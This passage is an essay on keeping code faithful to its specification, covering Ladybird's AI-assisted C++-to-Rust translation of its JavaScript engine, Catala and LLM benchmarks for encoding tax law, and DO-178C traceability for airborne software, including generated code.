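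The translation took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand. He does not mention anyone reading the whole translation against the original. At 300 lines an hour, such a reading would have taken about 83 hours, roughly as long as the translation itself.

### Why the Rust code copies C++ habits

Kling required the Rust version's output to be byte-for-byte identical to the C++ version's. For any JavaScript program, it had to build the same syntax tree and generate the same bytecode. This is much stricter than requiring both versions to run the program correctly, because different bytecode can produce the same result.

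One such choice is where to keep intermediate values. To calculate `a * b + c * d`, the engine has to store the first product in a numbered slot, called a register, while it works out the second. Suppose registers 3 and 7 are free, and 7 became free more recently. A generator that takes the lowest free number will use register 3, while one that takes the most recently freed register will use 7. The resulting programs compute the same sum, but a byte-for-byte comparison reports a difference.

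A comparison that ignored register numbers would avoid this false alarm but could miss a serious error. If the generator put the second product in the same register as the first, it would overwrite the first product, and the only sign in the bytecode would be a wrong register number. Kling instead had the Rust code allocate registers the way the C++ code does.

Kling describes compatibility with the C++ version as the top priority and correctness as "a close second". This order makes the comparison easy to interpret, because every difference is a mistake in the translation. If the agents had also corrected old errors, someone would have had to decide whether each difference was a correction or a new mistake.

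So the Rust code stays close to its specification mainly to support an automatic comparison. The closeness probably also helps programmers, who have to trace any difference the comparison detects to its cause. That is easier if each step in the Rust code has an obvious counterpart in the C++ code.

### The evidence that the versions agree

Kling ran 52,898 tests from test262 and 12,461 of the project's own, and the change to Rust broke none of them. None of the JavaScript benchmarks that the project tracks became slower. He also browsed the web with the original and Rust versions running side by side, checking that they produced the same output for every script.

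According to Ladybird's February 2026 newsletter, anyone could turn on the same comparison with one setting and switch back to the C++ version with another. Ladybird (2026) explained when it added the Rust code that, in comparison mode, the program stopped as soon as the two versions disagreed. A difference that might otherwise have gone unnoticed would therefore have caused a crash that somebody was likely to report.

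Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, writes that the project was less risky to give to AI agents because it had an excellent conformance suite and a trusted implementation to compare with. Few teams have both. For example, a company with a thirty-year-old billing system has the old program, but often no independent tests of what it should do.

### What identical output leaves open

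If the C++ version implements part of the JavaScript standard incorrectly, a perfect translation reproduces the error, and comparing the two versions reveals no difference. Test262 can catch some of these errors because its expected results come from the standard and not from Ladybird's old code. But a test that failed before the translation and still fails afterwards does not count as a regression. Ladybird's April 2026 newsletter gives a pass rate of 97.8% on a newly imported copy of test262 (52,045 of 53,207 tests), which leaves 1,162 failures. Many of these may come from parts of the engine that Kling did not translate, but they show that an engine can have errors even when a translation causes no regressions.

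The comparison also covers only the scripts that somebody ran. Suppose the 65,359 tests were a random sample of all the scripts on the web, and the two versions agreed on every one. If they really disagree on a share $p$ of scripts, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^{65{,}359}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{65{,}359} \approx 0.0046\%$$

so the tests alone could not rule out a disagreement on one script in 22,000. A popular browser would meet such scripts constantly. The calculation is only a rough guide, since conformance tests are not a random sample. They deliberately probe unusual features, which makes them better at finding some errors, but they are usually short and may miss combinations that occur in large programs. Kling's browsing sessions help to fill that gap, although he does not say how many pages he visited.

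In October 2026, Ladybird added a JIT compiler, which translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. According to that month's Ladybird newsletter, the developers tested it with a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates test inputs, including ones nobody has thought of. They ran the same code in the compiler and the ordinary interpreter and compared the results. A fuzzer could have tested the February translation in the same way, though even millions of generated scripts would not cover every possible one.

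Some faults do not appear in the compared output. remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph* (2026), a public copy of Ladybird's change history, records one that the developers fixed on 25 February, two days after Kling's announcement. JavaScript engines have a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, and the Rust code must stop it from running during compilation. Five of the seven functions that start compilation did this, but the two that handle modules and built-in files did not. Omitting this step would not normally change the bytecode, because it matters only if the collector runs at the wrong moment. A person reading the seven functions side by side could have noticed the missing line.

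The developers fixed another fault on 31 March, in the layer where Rust and C++ exchange data. The C++ code assumed that every string from Rust had a valid memory address, which was not true of empty strings. The browser crashed when it loaded Ladybird's GitHub page, as the history at remotebranch.eu shows. It is unclear whether the February translation introduced this fault.

Even a flawless translation would not have made Ladybird high-assurance software. In *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) invited people to attack the first public test version, released on 23 November, and made no promises about its security.

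### The cost of imitation

Kling admits that the translated code is not idiomatic Rust and that much of it could be simpler. He planned to clean it up once the project was ready to give up the C++ version.

Until then, the developers had to maintain two versions. One change combined several move instructions into one, which made many programs faster. According to the history at remotebranch.eu, they had to write this change in both C++ and Rust. They also could not improve register allocation in only one version, because the two versions' bytecode would no longer match.

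According to the history at remotebranch.eu, this period lasted only until 19 March, 24 days after the announcement, when the developers removed the switch to the C++ version and the comparison mode. Ladybird's March 2026 newsletter reports that they deleted the whole C++ version of these parts, about 20,000 lines, and then removed code that had existed only to keep the two versions compatible.

The developers then changed the register allocator in April. Until then, it had searched all the free registers for the lowest-numbered one each time it needed a register. These searches took about 800 milliseconds while the browser loaded x.com. With no C++ version left to match, the developers replaced the search with a stack, which hands out the most recently freed register. The stack takes a single step per request, whereas the search made up to 1,000 comparisons if 1,000 registers were free.

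In March the developers also shrank the Rust code's syntax trees, cutting one common kind of entry from 56 bytes to 16 and another from 88 to 32. This reduced memory use by 15% when the browser parsed very large scripts. In April they stopped the parser from making repeated copies of names, which made it 1.14 times as fast on a collection of scripts from real websites.

The C++ version is therefore gone, and the clean-up has begun. The March and April newsletters describe individual improvements, mostly to speed or memory use, but neither describes the translated code as a whole as idiomatic. Developers can detect a slow allocator by measuring page load times, but benchmarks don't measure how readable a function is, so making the code easier to read is easier to postpone.

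### Literal translation in other languages

Ladybird's Rust code follows the original's algorithms closely but handles memory differently. According to the March newsletter, the parser is written in safe Rust, which made it straightforward to run on several processor threads at once. A translation that copied everything could have lost this benefit.

Suppose a C function adds up a list of numbers, given the list's memory address and length. If the caller passes a length of 11 for a list of 10, the function reads whatever lies in memory after the list. A literal Rust translation would take the same address and length and have the same bug. It would also have to be marked `unsafe`, which allows operations the compiler cannot check. Idiomatic Rust would use a slice, a reference to the list that carries its own length, so the caller could not pass a wrong one. The literal version matches the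 original on more inputs, but the original is broken on all of those extra inputs.

Moving old business software from COBOL to Java raises a different problem, because apparent oddities in the original may be intentional. By default, COBOL drops digits that don't fit when it stores a result. Suppose a bank charges a 1.5% fee on a payment of 33.70 euros. The exact fee is 0.5055 euros, which a COBOL program would store as 0.50. A model asked for clean, modern Java might well round to the nearest cent and charge 0.51. If the dropped digits are evenly spread, rounding charges half a cent more per payment on average, or 5,000 euros per million payments. The old behaviour could be required by a contract or be an accident that nobody noticed, and a literal translation preserves it until someone finds out which.

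It also preserves the old program's structure. COBOL programs traditionally keep their data in one shared area that any part of the program can change. Java code written this way, which programmers mockingly call JOBOL, may give the right fees, but a Java programmer changing the fee has to check the whole program for side effects.

In both examples, the choice depends on what the team wants from the new language. A literal translation of the C function would defeat the purpose of moving to Rust. For the fee calculation, it makes sense to keep the arithmetic unchanged and restructure the code more freely, as long as the new program produces the same results from old payment records.

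### Translate first, restructure later

In Kling's practice, developers first translate the code closely and verify the result, then restructure it. The main advantage is that they look for one kind of mistake at a time. If an agent changes the language and the design together, a difference in output could come from either, and some differences may be deliberate. In the second stage, the developers work within a single language and can test each small change, such as replacing the register allocator, separately.

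The strictest check, comparing bytecode with the C++ version's, no longer works once restructuring begins. The new allocator numbers registers differently, so its bytecode would no longer match even if the C++ version still existed. A team can reduce the risk by keeping the last verified translation and checking that programs produce the same results in both versions. It would have to maintain that copy for a while, but AI agents make this less work than it used to be.

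Ladybird's later projects suggest that a team can choose a looser comparison from the start. Ladybird's May 2026 newsletter covers the translation of its HTML parser, which reads the text of web pages. The August 2026 newsletter covers its CSS parser, which reads the pages' style rules, and a new engine for applying those rules.

| New component | Reference | What the developers compared |
|---|---|---|
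| JavaScript lexer, parser and bytecode generator | C++ version | Syntax trees and bytecode, byte for byte |
| HTML parser | C++ version | The tree of page elements, on about 7,000 websites |
| CSS parser | C++ version | The parsed styles written out as text, over the full test suite |
| Style engine | A plain version without shortcuts | Output during replays of real websites, with millions of events each |
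| JavaScript JIT compiler | Interpreter | Results of running the same code |

The HTML parser outputs a tree of page elements, which doesn't show how the parser built it. A new parser can divide the work and store its data differently and still produce exactly the same tree. To produce identical output, new code has to imitate the old code's internal choices only where the output exposes them, as bytecode exposes register numbers. A team that wants idiomatic code from the start should therefore compare results that matter to users or to the next part of the program, and accept that a mismatch will be harder to trace to its cause.

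The developers moved the CSS parser the same way as the JavaScript code. They took one group of style rules at a time, ran both versions, and deleted the C++ code for each group only when no mismatches remained. The style engine's reference is instead a plain version that does the same job without the shortcuts that make the new engine fast. It serves as a kind of executable specification rather than old code due for deletion. The fast code can look completely different from this reference, as SymCrypt's does from NIST's pseudocode, but here the developers have only tests, and no proof, that the two versions match.

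Ladybird's developers also replaced the engine for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, but they wrote the new one from scratch in Rust instead of translating the old one. The old engine turned each pattern into bytecode without first building a syntax tree. That made it very hard to speed up, and a close translation would have kept the problem. The new engine builds a syntax tree and ran about six times as fast on one benchmark. To check it, the developers imported the regular-expression tests of V8 and WebKit, the engines behind Chrome and Safari.

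Ladybird never translated the same component both ways, so its experience cannot show which approach produces fewer errors or takes less work overall. It does suggest when each is reasonable. Close translation suited the JavaScript parser because the developers were content to keep its design for now and could compare its output exactly with the original's. A fresh design suited the regular-expression engine because the old structure was the problem and other browsers' developers had already written good tests.

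In June 2026 Ladybird stopped accepting code from outside its group of maintainers. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains that a large contribution used to be a sign of effort and good faith, but AI tools have made one easy to produce. He expects maintainers to understand every change and answer for its consequences, whether or not a person typed the code. For maintainers who had worked on the C++ engine for years, a close translation was probably the easiest version to take responsibility for in February. A newcomer who knows Rust but never saw the C++ code would not have that advantage and could not have guessed why the allocator always chose the lowest free number.

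## Tax law: code that keeps the structure of the statute

Lawyers are best placed to judge whether a government's tax software follows the statute, but few of them read ordinary code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe in *Catala* how French agencies deal with this. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed plain-language specification, and programmers write code from that, often without looking at the statute. The specification tends to be ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers then check the program mainly by writing test cases, and tight budgets limit how many they write.

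Another approach is to give the program the same structure as the statute, so that a lawyer can compare the two piece by piece. Researchers on legal expert systems have argued for this approach, which they call isomorphism, since about 1989.

### One piece of law, one piece of program

In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) require every item in the program to come from one self-contained unit of the law. A rule may not combine material from several sections, though a section may be split into several rules if the programming language requires it.

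Suppose section 63 of an Act defines pensionable age and ten other sections use the term. A programmer who copies the definition into the code for all ten has to find and change every copy when parliament amends section 63. If section 63 has its own rule in the code and the other sections' rules refer to it, the programmer only has to change that one rule.

Bench-Capon and Coenen's main argument is that test cases are not enough to check a legal program, because how it reaches an answer matters as well as whether the answer is right. An expert also has to compare the rules with the source. That is practical only if the expert can take out a single rule, see which text it represents, and trust that it represents all of that text. Users benefit too, because the program can explain its decisions in terms of sections they already know.

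Maintenance is the other big reason to keep the statute's structure. Bench-Capon and Coenen worked on a system for compensation claims against British Coal, where new judgments, regulations, policies and medical opinions required up to about 100 changes a year. Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal system, produced a pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen admitted that one encouraging project proves little and hoped others would test their claims by experiment.

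### Objections to isomorphism

The logic programmer Marek Sergot objected that much legislation is a mess after decades of amendments, and a program with the same structure will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that parliament will keep amending the messy text, so a programmer who tidies it up has to do so again after every amendment. The experts who check the program also know only the messy text. Their reply seems right for a law that changes every year, but less convincing for one that rarely changes.

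They answered the objection that such programs run slowly by saying that programmers can write a version close to the statute and have software derive a faster one from it. Microsoft's formal copy of the ML-KEM standard similarly allows a version close to the standard to be kept separate from a faster one.

A harder problem is that lawyers often disagree about what a provision means. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* (1993) points out that this conflicts with having a single rule for each provision. A tax program has to use one reading to produce a number, but if the rule sits next to its provision, a lawyer can at least see which reading was chosen and dispute it.

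Programs that match a statute section by section can still behave differently, even when everyone agrees on the wording. *Isomorphism and Argumentation* (Bench-Capon and Gordon, 2009) encodes some German provisions on family support in four ways, three of them isomorphic. The general rule obliges close relatives to support each other, and other sections release people who, for example, can't afford it. Suppose Max is too poor to support Gertrude. In one isomorphic version, his poverty is an argument against the obligation, and someone has to weigh it against the argument for. In another, his poverty makes the general rule inapplicable, so there is nothing to weigh. The two versions give different explanations and can differ on who has to prove what. The legal experts on the project preferred the second version. The text never describes one section as an exception to another, but the experts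 inferred this relationship from the order of the sections, which a section-by-section comparison ignores.

### Statute and code in one file

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, with the help of lawyers. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph immediately after it. A programmer and a lawyer write the file together. The designers expect lawyers to follow and review the code, not to write it.

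Catala also has a keyword for exceptions. Statutes usually give the general rule first and restrict it later, whereas programmers usually test for special cases first. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their main home keep some of the gain tax-free. The table shows a simplified version of the designers' code for the limit on that tax-free amount, and its last row extends the same pattern to another paragraph of the statute.

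| Section 121 | Catala |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) The tax-free gain may not exceed $250,000 | `definition gain_cap equals $250,000` |
| (b)(2)(A) For a joint return the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years | `exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000` |
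| (b)(4) The limit is also $500,000 for a surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death, if the couple met the conditions of (2)(A) just before it | `exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_4_applies consequence equals $500,000` |

Suppose a married couple makes a gain of $420,000. Under the general rule, $170,000 of it would be taxable. If the couple meets the conditions of (b)(2)(A), the exception applies and none of it is taxable. A separate rule states those conditions, with `or` where the statute has "either spouse" and `and` where it has "both spouses", so a lawyer can check them without knowing how to program.

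### What an if-else version hides

In a conventional language, a programmer might write the same rules like this:

```
if (joint and one_owned and both_used and not sold_recently) \
   or (widowed and months_since_death <= 24 and qualified_before):
    cap = 500000
else:
    cap = 250000
```

This code can be correct, but it moves the general rule to the end and combines two paragraphs of the statute in one condition. As with the merged functions in the pump example, someone has to split that condition to tell a widow which paragraph entitles her to the higher limit, or to change the amount in (b)(4) alone.

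The if-else version also hides conflicts between paragraphs. US law lets a widow file a joint return for the year in which her husband died. If she sells the house later that year, both exceptions may apply to her. The code above returns $500,000 without flagging the overlap. In Catala, as simplified in the table, the program stops with an error because two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them. The error is just a nuisance while the amounts are equal. But if Congress lowered the limit in (b)(4) to $400,000 and the programmer split the condition into two branches, the widow's limit would depend on which branch came first. Catala would still stop until someone decided which paragraph prevails, though the error appears only when somebody runs such a case.

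Catala code does not match the statute perfectly either. The code for paragraph (a) calculates an "uncapped" amount, a word that makes sense only after reading (b). The file also has to define things that the statute leaves unstated, such as periods of ownership. The designers coded the two-year ownership requirement as 730 days because a tax regulation counts every year as 365 days. They also had to settle whether the periods of ownership and use must overlap (they need not). Catala grew out of the work of Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who studies the logic of tax statutes. Grimmelmann's *When Law is Code* credits her with showing that coding a section can expose unexpected edge cases and drafting mistakes.

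### Statutes in an awkward order

The order of section 121 does not suit computation. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) depends on (b)(3), which comes after it, and the result of (a) depends on all the limits that follow. The Catala code keeps this order anyway. The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, works out which values each definition needs and sorts the definitions accordingly. It rejects circular definitions, but Merigoux and colleagues had never come across a circular reference in the laws they encoded.

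This partly answers Sergot, since a bad order no longer affects the calculation. Human readers still have to jump back and forth, as they do in the statute. Catala can help by printing a log for a particular taxpayer that lists each definition it used and where that definition appears in the law.

Sorting isn't enough for (b)(2)(B), which gives couples who fail the test in (A) the sum of the limits that each spouse would have had "if such spouses had not been married". The programmer has to apply the rules for single people to each spouse, which takes a separate unit of code with no counterpart in the statute.

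Lawyers who review the Catala file also rely on the compiler to translate it correctly. Merigoux and colleagues proved the most delicate step correct, but their proof covers a copy of that step, not the one in the compiler people use. Each version is about 100 lines long, and the designers compared them by eye.

Encoding section 121(a) to (b)(4), about 15% of the section, took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. The team also encoded all of French family benefits, which involve 27 articles of the social security code. When they compared the program's results with the official online simulator, they found no differences. They then read the simulator's source code and noticed that it omitted an exception for the overseas territories, where the income cap does not apply to families with one child. The simulator's developers fixed the error. This suggests that reading works better than testing,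 at least for rare cases, though the team already knew the law well by then.

### Scoring AI translations against human ones

The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and people need hours to translate each section into code, so AI models could obviously help. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 591 provisions of French law that people had already translated into Catala. A model receives the text of a provision and the relevant declarations and must write the code. The researchers set aside 89 provisions for testing.

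They scored the results in five ways. One is whether the code has valid syntax. The other four measure how close the code is to the human translation, by shared character sequences, by similarity of meaning as judged by a language model, by the number of edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the other, and by a combined measure called CodeBLEU.

GPT-4.1 had probably never seen Catala, and without examples only 2.2% of its answers were valid code. With 16 similar examples in the prompt, 88.8% were valid. The best model overall was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained on the other provisions. It produced valid code 93.3% of the time, but its syntax trees still needed edits equal to about 40% of their size to match those of the human-written code. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

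The scores are a poor guide to legal correctness. One model lost points for writing that a rule applied up to and including 30 April 2023, which means the same as the human version's "before 1 May 2023". Conversely, one component of CodeBLEU gives keywords five times the weight of other words and numbers, so writing 8,118 euros instead of 8,181 would hardly lower the score. Some provisions don't include the dates they take effect or expire, and the models made up the dates. One model kept a housing-benefit rule in force until the end of 2023, three months too long.

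Another answer left out an exception introduced by "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of"), tried to put everything into one condition, and added a date that was not in the text. The code was also invalid Catala, so a computer would have rejected it. A valid version with the same omission would have passed, because the researchers did not run the code on any cases. They think the output could help a lawyer and programmer working together but should not be used unchanged.

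### Similar structure, different results

Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had GPT-4o copy the structure of a statute into Python. They defined classes (templates for data) for sections, rules, conditions, references and other parts of the law, and the model filled them in for each paragraph. For example, one paragraph of Maryland law lets companies delay telling customers about a data breach if the police say the news would harm an investigation, and a later paragraph requires them to tell customers once that danger has passed. The Python code places each rule inside its section and records that the second rule follows from the first.

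The output passed 89.4% of the tests on data-breach laws from states that the researchers had not used for the examples. These tests check whether the code matches a human's annotation of the paragraph, not whether it decides cases correctly. The code can't decide cases because its conditions are still pieces of English text. Only 40% of paragraphs passed every test on the first attempt, and 62.1% did so in at least one of three attempts.

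The model found 93.4% of the terms that a law defines. It did worst on the links between rules, such as "is an exception to", and got only 45.8% of the links in the human annotation right. It still passed 85% of the tests on links, because most paragraphs have few links and leaving a field empty is often correct. The 89.4% figure therefore overstates how well the model preserved the part of the structure that Catala's designers care about most.

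Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, measured structure and results separately. On a Dutch government website, people can check whether they need a permit, for example to put up a wind turbine. The website uses decision models, which are networks of small tables that lead from a user's answers to a result. Graus had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 of these models from the legal text, and ran 58 of the recreated models on thousands of combinations of answers. When GPT-5.1 was given the questions and possible results to use, its models gave the same result as the official ones in slightly more than half of cases on average.

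| Decision model | Structural similarity (0 to 1) | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine noise | 0.85 | 30% |
| Alarm installation | 0.37 | 100% |

The model for alarm installations used two decision tables where the official version has nine, but still gave the right answer every time. The model for wind turbine noise looked much like the official one but had the wrong rules in its tables. Among the generated models with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36% agreed with the official version in fewer than half of cases.

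Graus compared the generated models with the official ones, not with the statute. About half the nodes in the official models only pass a value along. These nodes reflect the developers' conventions, not the law, so removing them takes away nothing a lawyer needs to check. Both Graus and Lorenzo measured closeness to an earlier program, which matters for reviewing code against a statute only if that program was itself close to the statute.

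### Requiring both kinds of correspondence

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, work from US tax forms rather than the statute, and require the code to match the forms in both structure and results. Structural correspondence means that every box and schedule on a form has a counterpart in the code. Denotational correspondence means that each counterpart computes what the instructions for that box prescribe.

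Their system, published in October 2026, first creates an empty function for every box to be calculated. A language model fills in the functions from the official instructions. The system then runs the program on a few completed tax returns and compares every box. If a value is wrong, the model rewrites only that box's function.

One function, for example, has the number of line 5e of Schedule A in its name. It limits the deduction for state and local taxes to $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never to less than $10,000 (married people who file separately have lower figures). With an income of $550,000, the limit is

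$$40{,}000 - 0.30 \cdot (550{,}000 - 500{,}000) = 25{,}000$$

A tax adviser could check this against the instructions for line 5e without reading the rest of the program, which has more than 10,000 lines.

Han and colleagues tested the finished programs on 51 accountant-written returns that the system had never seen. They report that the best model working alone got 66% of returns entirely right, while the full system got 100%. The table gives the share of correct returns by tax year for three of the models they tested.

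| Method | GPT-6, 2025 | GPT-6, 2024 | GPT-5.5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2024 | Opus 5.5, 2025 | Opus 5.5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program, with web search | 66% | – | – | – | 64% | – |
| Program written in one pass | 95% | 100% | 17.5% | 29.4% | 52.5% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary debugging | 100% | 86.3% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 95% | 76.5% |
| Law and Order | 100% | 100% | 95% | 35.3% | 85% | 92.2% |

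For GPT-6, most of the improvement came from writing a program instead of calculating each return directly. Repairing the program box by box added the last five percentage points for 2025, and ordinary debugging did just as well. The 66% and the 100% may not cover the same returns, because the 2025 percentages are consistent with a total of 50 returns for the models without a program and 40 for those with one. Only the 2024 percentages are consistent with all 51.

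Still, one pattern supports the old argument about maintenance, that a correction is less likely to damage something else if each function corresponds to one box. Ordinary debugging made two of the 2024 programs worse, while repairing single boxes never made a program worse. The evidence is thin, because GPT-5.5 gained far more from ordinary debugging in 2024 but far more from Law and Order in 2025.

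The test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, so code with a perfect score could still contain errors. Han and colleagues had an AI agent try to prove that Opus's functions for 50 boxes always give the same results as a reference program. The agent succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven proofs failed because of mistakes in Opus's code, and one failed because of a mistake in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

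Working from forms avoids awkward order, because the tax agency has already arranged the calculation in steps. It also follows Bench-Capon and Coenen's advice to match whichever document the users work from, even if that is a manual rather than the law. But a form has less legal authority than the statute. If the agency misread section 121 when it designed the form, the code will contain the same mistake, and a lawyer can find it only by comparing the form with the statute.

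### Do lawyers find more errors?

The closest thing to a test with lawyers is a small study by Merigoux and colleagues. They gave 15 French law students a short introduction to Catala and section 121, showed them the code for paragraph (a), and asked whether they could read it without getting a headache, link it to the meaning of the law, and certify that it did exactly what the law requires. After a question-and-answer session, the students answered the same questions again. Most responses were fairly positive, but those about certifying the code were mixed. Merigoux and colleagues suspect that the students didn't know US tax law well enough, and acknowledge that the study wasn't scientifically rigorous.

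The students reported how they felt about the code, but nobody measured how many errors they could find or compared them with a group that read the same rules in ordinary code. None of the AI studies had lawyers review the output. So more than thirty years after Bench-Capon and Coenen called for experiments, nobody has tested whether lawyers find more errors in code that keeps the statute's structure.

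Catala places the statute's text beside the code and also organizes the code by the statute's rules and exceptions. An experiment would have to separate the effects of these two features. Tax lawyers could look for the same planted errors in Catala with the text, in Catala without it, and in if-else code with the relevant paragraphs as comments. If the lawyers did equally well with the first and third versions, agencies could get most of the benefit by adding the statute's text as comments to the programs they already have.

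## Airborne software: tracing generated code to its requirements

Aviation manufacturers have to record which requirement each part of their code implements, and in most cases someone has to read the code and confirm that it does so. These demands come from DO-178C, a standard completed in 2011 by RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aviation. Neither DO-178C nor any other aviation rule requires code to look like its specification. Umer (2025) points out in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* that the standard specifies what a manufacturer must achieve but leaves the method open.

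### Requirements in layers

Engineers working under DO-178C write two levels of software requirements between the aircraft's requirements and the code. The high-level requirements state what the software must do. Engineers then design the architecture (the components and the data that passes between them) and write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Trace links connect each requirement to those above and below it. Engineers must justify any requirement that doesn't come from the level above.

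*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) gives a public example from a research project in Montreal. The researchers developed software that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft. They started with 19 system requirements, inspired by a NASA document, and turned them into 16 high-level requirements and at least 32 low-level ones. The table traces one of the 19 system requirements.

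| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement SRATS_002 | Calculate the surveillance volume from the detection range and the horizontal and vertical fields of view |
| High-level requirement HLR_001 | Detect traffic within the surveillance volume (a note says that these three characteristics define it) |
| Low-level requirement LLR-002 | Check that `DetectionRange`, `AzimuthFOR` and `ElevationFOR` are within safe operating ranges |
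| Source code | Functions of the traffic detection component |

The low-level requirement names the inputs, so a programmer would probably use the same names without being told to. DO-178C does not require the names to match, but its layers of requirements make a match more likely because the last step from requirement to code is so short.

The table also shows why links need checking. SRATS_002 requires the software to calculate the surveillance volume, whereas HLR_001 only mentions in a note what defines that volume. The component's design does include the calculation, but a reviewer has to read the texts at both ends of the link to find that out.

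### What a review of the code must establish

DO-178C lists six properties that reviewers have to confirm, by reading the code or with the help of tools.

| Property | What the reviewer confirms |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the low-level requirements | The code does everything they require and contains no undocumented functions |
| Compliance with the architecture | Data and control pass between components as designed |
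| Verifiability | People can test the code without altering it |
| Conformity to standards | The code follows the project's coding rules, including limits on complexity |
| Traceability | Every low-level requirement has code that implements it |
| Accuracy and consistency | The code is free of faults such as overflowing numbers and unset variables |

The standard comes closest to requiring fidelity of form when it requires code to comply with the architecture. The drone's architecture has one component that ranks threats and another that chooses a manoeuvre. Code that merged them would probably fail this check even if the drone flew the same way. But the architecture is the manufacturer's own document, so the engineers could revise it to match the code and review it again.

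According to *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025), manufacturers must trace each system requirement all the way to its test results and record who did what, when and to which document or file. They mostly do this by hand at the end of a project, in large spreadsheets. Ribeiro and colleagues built tools that update the records whenever a programmer submits a change.

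### How the demands grow with the danger

A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Umer gives the flight control computer as a typical Level A system, because its failure could destroy the aircraft.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise | Check of code against low-level requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
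| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision | By someone other than the author |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision | By someone other than the author |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement | Required, but the author may do it |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code | Not required |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing | Not required |

Suppose the drone's software reports an aircraft only if its range, horizontal angle and vertical angle are all within limits. Level C needs only one test, with all three within limits, to run the line that makes the report. Level B also needs a test in which the software makes no report. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time. Testing every combination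 would take eight. For a decision with ten conditions, Level A would take 11 tests, and testing every combination would take 1,024.

Keeping the form of the code close to its specification therefore matters most to reviewers at Levels A to C. At Level D, the manufacturer must test the software against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to compare the source code with anything.

### Two routes for generated code

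Aircraft makers have used code generators for decades. Engineers draw a model, a diagram of connected blocks that each perform a small operation, and the generator turns it into code. The manufacturer can then review the code as if a person had written it, or qualify the generator by gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for people to skip some of those checks. DO-330, a companion standard, describes how to qualify a tool.

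*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a code-checking tool, lists what qualification involves: a document stating what the tool must do and what its limits are, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. For a generator that writes Level A code, this work is about as demanding as it is for Level A software itself.

A conventional generator can meet these demands because its makers can specify in advance what it should produce. For example, the tool's requirements can state that a block testing whether an angle is at most 110 degrees always becomes a `<=` comparison with the same two values in the same order. The makers can test that rule for each type of number and each setting, then do the same for the other permitted blocks and for combinations of them. Since the same model, settings and version always give the same code,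 the test results also apply to new models. Flight-control manufacturers already use a qualified generator, the KCG tool in the modelling product SCADE.

A language model has no such list of permitted inputs. The sentence "report traffic within 110 degrees" leaves unclear whether exactly 110 counts, so a model could write `<=` on one run and `<` on the next. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) cites a study by Ouyang et al. in which ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt varied in correctness, style and complexity. The models in that study are old, but newer ones still usually generate text partly at random.

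Developers could remove most of this variation by fixing the model's version, hardware and settings and turning off the random choice. The same prompt would then give the same code, but a slightly reworded prompt could still give something different, and nobody could state the right output for every prompt beforehand. Frequent updates are another obstacle. AI companies release new models every few months, and the ESBMC survey warns that each release that changes a tool's capabilities may need qualifying again.

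Once a language model has written a file, the manufacturer can still store that version and review it like any other, and it no longer matters what a second run would have produced. Variation between runs becomes a problem again when a requirement changes. A model that regenerates the whole file may restructure functions unrelated to the change, and reviewers then have to read those again too. Letting the model edit only the functions linked to the changed requirement would be safer.

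Manufacturers could also combine the two kinds of tool. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that draft high-level requirements as text and low-level requirements as a model. Engineers would review the drafts, and a qualified generator could then write the code. Microsoft divides the work on ML-KEM in a similar way.

### The collision avoidance project

Zrelli and colleagues used a conventional code generator, Embedded Coder, and aimed to meet the Level B objectives. The project was a research case study, and the team did not finish the integration phase, in which engineers combine and test the complete system.

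The first serious problem was in the requirements. The team translated them into Alloy, a language for describing systems precisely, and a program searched for situations that broke the intended rules. It found one in which the drone detected a threat but did not start a manoeuvre, so code that followed the requirements exactly could have let the drone collide with another aircraft. HLR_008 did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and HLR_009 did not specify which threat took priority if there were several. The team rewrote both and added two requirements to clarify them.

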